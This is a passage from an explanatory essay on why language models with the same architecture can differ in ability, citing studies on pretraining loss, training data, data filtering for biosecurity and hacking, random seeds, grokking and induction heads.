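GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, scored ten points higher. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with equal losses may therefore have very unequal abilities, and a model with a lower loss may be weaker than one with a higher loss.

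### The faster fall in 2026

The losses also fell much faster in 2026 than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

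The Chinchilla formula does not predict this from steady growth in size. Each further multiplication of N or D removes less loss than the one before, so if a developer multiplies both by the same factor every year, the loss should fall more and more slowly. To make it fall seven times as fast, the developer would have to raise the yearly factor to at least the seventh power. A developer who had been doubling the weights and the text each year would have to start multiplying them by at least 128, and one who had been quadrupling them, by more than 16,000.

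But OpenAI's growth may not have been steady. thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and it kept adding computers. Around March 2026 it solved its problems and could use all of this at once, so the slow and fast periods were parts of one delayed trend. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model of that time, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is true, but thinks it should be the default unless someone offers a better one.

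Similarly, a footnote in OpenAI's post attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI had already helped design the most recent models. The footnote does not separate the effect of research from that of computing power. The post also omits how many weights the models have, how much text they learned from and how their architectures differ. The figures are therefore good evidence that the loss fell quickly, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the fall came from size, or whether the architecture stayed the same.

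There are some doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made in those years and make the later acceleration look larger than it was. But a change in 2024 could not have caused a fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the test set is small. Microsoft has since measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other company has reached this range.

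Evidence from Anthropic suggests that computing power need not be the main cause. According to Kaplan's post, as reported in IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. At about six operations per weight per token, Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵. Most of these Claude models therefore used less than three times as many operations as Llama.

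METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, a Spanish news report in Xataka, describes METR's finding that scores on the capability index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its researchers guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in development. These findings concern finished models, including their post-training, rather than pretraining loss, so they cannot settle what happened at OpenAI. Anthropic removed the breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms from the public version.

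Smaller public experiments show how much the loss or score can change when the amount of computation stays the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different text are not comparable. Using the newer text was equivalent to using up to 12.0 times more computing power, and using the newer recipes, which changed both the architecture and the training method, was equivalent to using 3.7 times more.

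These ratios may not hold for large models. Patel and Han think that carefully selecting text matters less when a network has spare capacity, and that improved recipes have mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) likewise describes many training improvements as having little or no benefit in small runs but more as runs get larger. Small experiments would then underestimate that benefit, and the gain from enlarging a network would depend on the recipe the developer had already chosen.

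## Experiments that change only the training data

The Chinchilla formula includes the number of training tokens but not their content. A trillion tokens of chess games would count the same as a trillion tokens of textbooks, though the two would almost certainly produce different models. Some researchers have therefore kept the configuration and training method the same and changed only the data. Depending on what they changed, the resulting models lacked particular facts, were weaker at a skill, or could not learn anything new from a prompt.

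### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Nobody had designed the architecture or the training objective to produce it. The ability became prominent as transformers were replacing recurrent networks such as the LSTM, so the new architecture was an obvious explanation. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested another possible explanation, statistical patterns in the training data.

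The experiment used images because they are easier to control than text. The dataset contained 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A transformer with 12 layers and a width of 64 received eight images, each followed by a number as its label, and then had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising the labels in its weights or, if the ninth character had appeared among the eight, by copying its label from there.

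Two tests distinguished these methods. In the test of in-context learning, the eight images showed two characters the network had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Guessing would be right half the time. In the test of memory, the ninth image showed a familiar character that was not among the eight, and guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

The researchers then varied the training sequences. In a "bursty" sequence, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight images. In the other sequences, they chose all the characters at random. Ordinary text is bursty too, since a surname that is rare in the language may occur ten times in one article. As the share of bursty sequences in the training data rose, the network got better at learning from the prompt and worse at remembering labels.

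With 90% of the sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 also improved in-context learning, and rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 characters improved it further. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters. It also became stronger when the researchers made the characters harder to recognise by using all 20 drawings of each one instead of a single drawing. This hindered memorising more than it hindered learning from the prompt.

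In these experiments, networks got better at one method at the expense of the other, whereas large language models can do both. Chan and colleagues obtained both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They gave the character of rank *x* a probability proportional to

1/xᵅ

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the network learned only from the prompt. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29% of the draws, and the rarest appears about once in 128,000 draws. At this setting, the network memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from the prompt. A higher α weakened its learning from the prompt. Word frequencies in many languages follow this formula with α close to 1, although the best value for a network may depend on how it is trained.

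A transformer can fail to learn from its prompt because of its training data, even when another network with the same configuration succeeds. The failing network lacks a way of learning, which no single fact would provide.

But when the researchers replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a simpler recurrent network of the same depth and number of weights, neither ever beat chance on the in-context test. In this experiment, in-context learning appeared only with both a transformer and certain kinds of training data.

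### How many tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how varied the training data must be before a transformer can handle a task it has never met. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The network read 16 pairs of *x* and *y*, where *x* was another list of eight numbers and

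y = w · x + noise

The model had to predict each *y* from the pairs before it. This is like working out the prices of eight goods from a series of bills that each list the quantities and a slightly inaccurate total.

The transformer used the GPT-2 design, with 8 layers and a width of 128, and trained on 128 million sequences. The researchers varied how many different lists *w* the sequences came from. They compared the network's predictions with those of two ideal methods.

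The first method remembers every list in the training data. It gives each remembered list wᵢ a weight that depends on how well the list fits the examples so far,

exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and then takes the weighted average of the lists. Nothing does better on the training tasks, but on a new task this method can only blend old lists. The second method, ridge regression, stores no lists. It calculates an estimate directly from the examples:

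ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is the table of inputs so far, y is the list of outputs, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This method is best when the hidden list could be any list drawn from a normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method, doing very well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it gradually got better at new tasks, and at 32,768 it did about as well on them as ridge regression.

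A sharper change appeared when the researchers added more sequences without adding new tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the network rely more on memory and do worse on new tasks, but with 32,768 or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. Training a smaller network for four times as long did not move its threshold. Whether more data helps with new tasks therefore depends on how varied the data are, which a formula that counts only tokens cannot capture.

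The larger network needed more variety than the smaller one. The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a network with 4 layers and a width of 64, and between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the one with 8 layers. If both trained on 8,192 tasks, more sequences would therefore push the small network towards the general method and the large one towards memorising. Widening the larger network further did not change its threshold, so the need for variety does not always grow with size.

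A moderate number of tasks was enough to cover a vast range of possible ones. When the researchers lengthened the hidden lists from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ tasks to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶, even though the space of possible lists grew exponentially.

Above the threshold, the network came close to ridge regression, even though remembering the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. It therefore learned a more general method than the one that would have predicted its training data best. This also bears on the argument from process, which assumes that a network trained on prediction can learn only the patterns that its training rewards.

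*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers the explanation that training balances how well a method fits the data against how complicated it is. Memorising more tasks takes more storage, while a general method stays equally complicated however many tasks there are. When there are many tasks, a network may therefore use the general method first and turn to memorising only after much more training. The paper finds that this delay grows more than proportionally to the number of tasks. Chan and colleagues had seen a similar change in some of their networks, which learned from the prompt early in training and later relied on memorised labels.

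On this account, the threshold might depend partly on how long a network trains, although Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this in their longer runs. They also point out that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so their figures cannot show how varied a language model's training text needs to be. But the figures do help explain why Lake and Baroni's varied training episodes worked.

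### One recipe and many collections of text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of control to language models. It offered researchers a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the architecture, training recipe and tests for each of several model sizes. Participants could change only the training text.

The table shows results for 7-billion-weight models, each trained on about 138 billion tokens. The score is an average over 22 tests, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

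| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| C4, an older collection of cleaned web pages | 34 |
| RefinedWeb, a newer and more carefully filtered collection | 37 |
| Pages chosen by Li and colleagues' classifier | 41 |

The classifier was a simple program that had learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of good text: instructions paired with answers, and popular explanations from Reddit. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of pages it rated highest. When they used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the score was only about 36, so the text most like an encyclopedia was not the best for training.

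A 7-billion-weight model trained on much more of the improved data, 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU. Gopher scored 60% with 40 times as many weights and, by the usual estimate, almost five times as much training computation. The two models also differ in design and amount of training text, so the choice of text can explain only part of this difference.

These scores do not show what the model trained on C4 was missing. The better pages may have contained more facts or clearer examples of reasoning. The classifier also favoured text with questions and answers, so the pages may have made the model more familiar with them, in which case some of the improvement would come from elicitation. Patel and Han's later comparison of older and newer text has the same problem, because an average over ten benchmarks does not show which abilities the text supplied.

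### Removing dangerous biology

Removing one subject from the training text and leaving the rest alone makes it easier to tell what a model is missing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text that had been automatically filtered to remove documents on the dangerous topics. The filter flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, and in one version a trained classifier then checked the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

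Testing for the ability to build a weapon would itself be dangerous, so the team used multiple-choice questions about related biology. The filtered models scored much closer to chance than the models trained on ordinary text. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests.

A low score could also mean that a model has the knowledge but does not show it. The team therefore trained the filtered models further on dangerous material, as someone might do after downloading a model's weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining could withstand.

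The suppressed models regained the knowledge with far less training than the filtered models needed to learn it, so by Harding and Sharadin's test the suppressed models had probably kept more of it. But the filtered models had the same architecture as the unfiltered ones, so their design did not prevent them from learning the material.

The filtered models could still answer questions using dangerous biological information in their prompt, such as text a search tool had found. Filtering had therefore removed knowledge but left the general skills needed to apply it. The claim that such a model "cannot" answer a question about dangerous biology is true only if the model has no access to the relevant documents.

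### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing the data had a smaller effect on a skill in a much larger model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of its earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. According to a Russian-language news report, kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, both models have the same architecture, with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time.

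Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses as post-training continued, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. For the version whose weights it planned to publish, the company removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

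It compared the two versions on its own hacking test, which uses recently discovered flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model receives a program's source code, a finished copy of the program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
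| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival model with public weights | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

Only the comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro comes close to isolating the effect of the data. Filtering out that data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the filtered version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

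The remaining score suggests that most of this hacking ability did not depend on the removed material. To find a flaw in a program, a model must read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, run tests and correct its own mistakes, and ordinary programming teaches all of these skills. K3.1 Pro was much better than K3 at such work, scoring 65.7% to K3's 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, according to kv.by. Removing the rest of the hacking ability might therefore also remove some general coding ability.

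Another possible reason is that Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining was still in the weights when the filtering began, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their text from the start. Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant documents, and as Maier notes, the company's announcement gives no details of the training data. The difference between the two experiments is what one would expect if filtering works better for knowledge than for skills, but for these reasons it does not prove that.

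The filtered model still solves 81% of the tasks, which also matters for safety. Moonshot said it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*), and it placed the model behind the best closed ones. But the filtered model solves more than twice as many of the tasks as K3. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Users can also train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, starting from a model that already solves most of the tasks.

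## Repeating the same training run and looking inside

Two networks with the same architecture, size and training text can still have different abilities, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, notes that nobody can predict which seeds will work well, so the usual approach is to try several. Yet 24 of the 85 language-processing papers he examined used a single fixed seed. If someone trains only one network and it fails, another seed might have succeeded.

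### Two clusters of outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks. At each model size, they trained 200 networks to add and 250 to count, varying only the seed. The addition networks practised with numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The counting networks practised counting from one number to another over sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60.

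At many sizes, the addition networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly, with few networks in between. The networks that did badly lacked an ability that others with the same configuration and training data had, so neither the architecture nor the size ruled it out.

Such a split can look like a sudden jump as networks grow. Suppose that a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and larger networks succeed more often:

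| Size of network | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The chance of success and the average score both rise gradually with network size. But a researcher who trains only one network of each size has a 68% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. A second researcher might see this jump at a different size.

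This is roughly what happened in the addition task. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs that got at least 20% of the sums right mostly grew gradually. In the counting task, the shape of the curve depended on the seed. Seed 93 gave a sudden jump, and seed 205 gave a nearly straight line.

No addition network generalised to longer sums unless it had at least three layers (at a width of 512) or two attention heads per layer (with six layers). From those sizes up, some seeds succeeded, but most failed until the networks were larger still. One-layer networks never learned to count past their training length at any width, though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on. A few failed runs are therefore weak evidence of a limit, but hundreds at one depth, across many widths, are fairly strong evidence, at least for that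 training method.

A third experiment tested English grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary instead would write "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Of 80 networks with six layers, most scored 100% on new questions that fitted only the correct rule, but some scored 0%, depending on the seed. Networks with three layers clustered around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently.

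The two groups in these experiments remained visible when the team measured loss instead of counting correct answers. All-or-nothing scoring therefore does not explain these jumps, though it explains many others that have been reported.

Training many large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so for a more realistic test the team started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output table with random numbers, then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it did not give answers in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model all scored around 25% or higher.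 This is limited evidence about what would happen if someone repeated all of pretraining, because the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the format, and all versions of a model started from mostly the same pretrained weights.

### Seeds in billion-weight models

Researchers have found smaller differences between separate pretraining runs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Changing the seed moved scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 points on BoolQ (a test of yes-or-no questions), and 8 or 9 points on two tests of retrieving facts from documents. Scores varied about as much when he kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting weights. If a new design beats an old one by two points in a single run of each, the gain could easily be luck.

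All of Allen-Zhu's models, whatever their design, failed at one simple kind of reasoning. They were given the birth years of three people and statements such as "Anna was born in the same year as Ben", and had to give Anna's birth year. They scored between 30% and 36%, no better than guessing. Allen-Zhu thinks that failures at complex reasoning usually come from shortcomings in the training data, such as too few examples of intermediate difficulty, not from the architecture.

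*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) looked for differences that ordinary tests miss. The researchers trained three models with 1 billion weights that differed only in their random seed. The models scored similarly on six tests. The largest gap was on a test where they scored 36.0%, 37.6% and 39.6%. The researchers then trained a classifier on up to a million texts from each model, and it correctly identified which model had written a new text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted words and parts of words was right 44.5% of the time, so most of the difference lay in how often the models used particular words. With longer training, models that differed only in their data order or starting weights became harder to tell apart.

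These models wrote slightly differently but had similar abilities. That is compatible with the wide splits Zhao and colleagues found, if the seed matters most for skills that a network is only just able to learn. A test that averages over many skills would hide most of this variation. Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If one run in ten failed to learn a skill, all three would still succeed 73% of the time.

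### One network before and after grokking

A model can also switch from one way of doing a task to a very different one during a single training run. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, which gave 12,769 possible sums. They trained a transformer with one layer and a width of 128 on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest.

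The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After thousands more passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement, which researchers call grokking, happened with all five seeds.

| Epochs | Training sums | New sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Accuracy rises to 100% | Mostly wrong | The network memorises answers |
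| 1,400 to 9,400 | All right | Mostly wrong | A general method develops alongside the memorised answers |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | All right | Accuracy rises to nearly 100% | The memorised answers fade |

Copies of the network saved after 5,000 and 14,000 epochs both fit the training examples perfectly, but only the later copy can add pairs of numbers that were not in those examples. Someone who tested the earlier copy might well have concluded that a one-layer transformer can only memorise sums.

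Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method from the weights. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30°, and the network would add 9 and 5 like this:

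1. The embeddings place 9 at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 at 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5.
2. Attention and the feed-forward sublayer combine them. The cosine of the total is 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These belong to an angle of 60°.
3. The output table gives each possible answer *c* the score 0.5 × cos(30°c) + 0.866 × sin(30°c). The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.866 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side of the clock.

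With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer on a single circle would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one above it scores about −2, because an answer that is close on one circle is usually far from the right one on others.

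There is good evidence that the network works like this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

They used the same two operations to track how the method developed during training. When they kept only the five frequencies, the loss began to fall thousands of epochs before the unedited network improved on new sums. When they removed only those five, the loss on the training sums rose during the same period, so the network was relying less on memory even though its training score had not changed. The network's seemingly sudden ability to solve new sums had therefore developed gradually over a long period.

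Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it once the network has learned both. Without weight decay or something with a similar effect, their networks never grokked. With enough training examples, the network improved on training sums and new sums at the same time.

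The early and late copies differ in kind by the standard that compares algorithms, because one looks up answers and the other calculates them. But the network changed gradually and contained both methods for thousands of epochs, so it is hard to say whether a copy from that period "can" add. Editing that copy's outputs to keep only certain frequencies can uncover part of the general method, but the researchers knew which frequencies to keep only because they had already studied the finished network.

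### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also give equally good answers using different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every token the same fixed attention. Both learned to add perfectly. The first used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. The second used a method that nobody had described before, which the paper calls the Pizza.

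The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.866, 0.5), so the halfway point is (−0.433, −0.25). For every pair of numbers that adds up to 2, as 9 and 5 do on this clock, the halfway point lies on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network has to find the nearest one, which is like finding which slice of a pizza the point is in.

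It can do this using absolute values, which a feed-forward sublayer computes easily, instead of multiplying the two inputs. In a simple version that Zhong and colleagues give, the network calculates two numbers from the halfway point (x, y):

|x| − |y| = 0.433 − 0.25 = 0.18

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (0.683 − 0.183) / 1.414 = 0.35

The point (0.18, 0.35) is at an angle of about 63°, close to the 60° of the number 2.

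The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a 12-hour clock, 4 and 10 are opposite each other, as are 5 and 11, so the midpoint of both pairs is the centre of the circle. The method can't distinguish the pairs, even though the first adds up to 2 and the second to 4. A clock with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. When the researchers left the Pizza network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, which are weak on different pairs, it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%. The Clock network got 100% with only three.

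Fixed attention is a change to the architecture, so this pair does not show that the seed alone can determine which of the two algorithms a network learns. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. The architecture influenced which algorithm the networks learned, although both algorithms led to perfect scores. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. The rest also added correctly, by methods that Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

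Whether the Clock and the Pizza differ in kind depends on how much detail is considered. Both place numbers on circles and read off an angle, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions all implement a single abstract algorithm. The tools of analysis can also make a difference look deeper than it is. Researchers had thought that networks performed modular multiplication by a messier and quite different method, because the weights seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this was an artefact of using an analysis designed for addition. An analysis suited to multiplication showed that the network reduces multiplication to addition.

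It does so with discrete logarithms. On a clock with the seven numbers 0 to 6, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 4 is 3⁴, 5 is 3⁵ and 6 is 3³. To multiply 4 by 5, one adds the exponents 4 and 5 to get 9, then subtracts a full cycle of 6 to get 3. The answer is 3³, or 6, which matches the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7.

### How induction heads form

Clock arithmetic is an artificial task, but language models go through a similarly abrupt change early in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) followed 34 transformers, including large ones, during training and looked for induction heads, the two-layer circuits that copy repeated patterns.

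One example is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which repeats the name "Dursley". The model splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens, "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose it has just reached "urs" for the second time.

1. In an earlier layer, a head has copied each token's predecessor into the list of numbers for that token. The list for the first "leys" therefore contains the information that "urs" came before it.
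2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "urs" searches for a token whose predecessor was "urs". It finds the first "leys".
3. The head copies "leys" to the current position and so raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training, so it is more general than a stored list of common phrases. But after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because the rule led them to predict "Dursley" again.

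In all the models with more than one layer, these heads formed within a short window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. For the large models, that was the first 1% or 2% of the run. Over that window, the models also became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed about the same. Two copies of a model saved before and after the window therefore have the same architecture and size and were trained on the same kind of text, but only the later one makes much use of patterns in its prompt.

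Timing alone does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement, since something else might have developed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues slightly changed the attention keys so that each key could include information about the previous token, which lets even a single layer form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement for the first time, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. In small models without feed-forward sublayers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

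*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same link in a small network that had to copy the correct one of two labels from its prompt. At first the network picked between the two at random. Its accuracy then jumped to 99.99% just as induction heads formed. When the researchers blocked the first layer's direct effect on the answer but left the induction heads intact, accuracy fell by only 0.01 points.

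### From small networks to large ones

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Later work suggests that induction heads explain less in large models than one would expect from the small ones. To complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model has to work out that the task is to name capitals. Looking for an earlier "Peru", as an induction head would, does not help. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found attention heads in GPT-J, a language model with public weights, whose outputs summarise a task of this kind. Adding such a summary, called a function vector, to the model's internal activity can make it do the task without any useful examples. Some of these heads behaved like induction heads, but others did not.

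In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave the models ten worked examples of a task and disabled selected heads by replacing their outputs with average values, which removes the information those heads carry. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

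The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss drops later in a passage, and induction heads affected that drop in all but the smallest models. The heads mattered much less for learning a task from examples.

The two mechanisms may also be linked. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

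Seven of the 12 models were Pythia models, which share a design and differ mainly in size. A large and a small model of one family can therefore both learn from examples but use different mechanisms. This means a larger model may not simply do more reliably what a smaller one already does, and findings about small models may not apply to large ones. Nanda and colleagues' method took a lot of manual work on a network that used a single circuit for a single task, and they caution that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks.

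It is also hard to find out how often large models differ in ability only because of their seed. Researchers would need to repeat a full pretraining run many times with different seeds, which would be extremely expensive at the scale of the leading models.

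## Released models that share an architecture, and what reinforcement learning adds

Few laboratories could afford to pretrain a large model many times, changing one thing each time. But companies often reuse a design, their own or a competitor's, and train it differently, so comparing their published models is a rougher version of that experiment. In one case, reinforcement learning alone raised the share of competition problems a model solved from about one in six to more than three in four.

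### The DeepSeek-V3 group

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. In most of its layers, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward sublayer, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on a later model, V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token.

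Several other models follow this design. DeepSeek-R1 has the same configuration and pretraining as V3 but different post-training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is larger, with about a trillion weights, and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 3 has fewer but larger experts. In the diagrams in Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, the overall stacks of V3 and DeepSeek's later V3.2 look similar, but V3.2 adds sparse attention, which lets each token draw on a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them.

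Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The following are its scores for these models and its estimates of how many operations their training took.

| Model | Released | Compared with V3 | Training operations | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 | 130.2–137.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Same configuration | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 | 137.4–145.2 |
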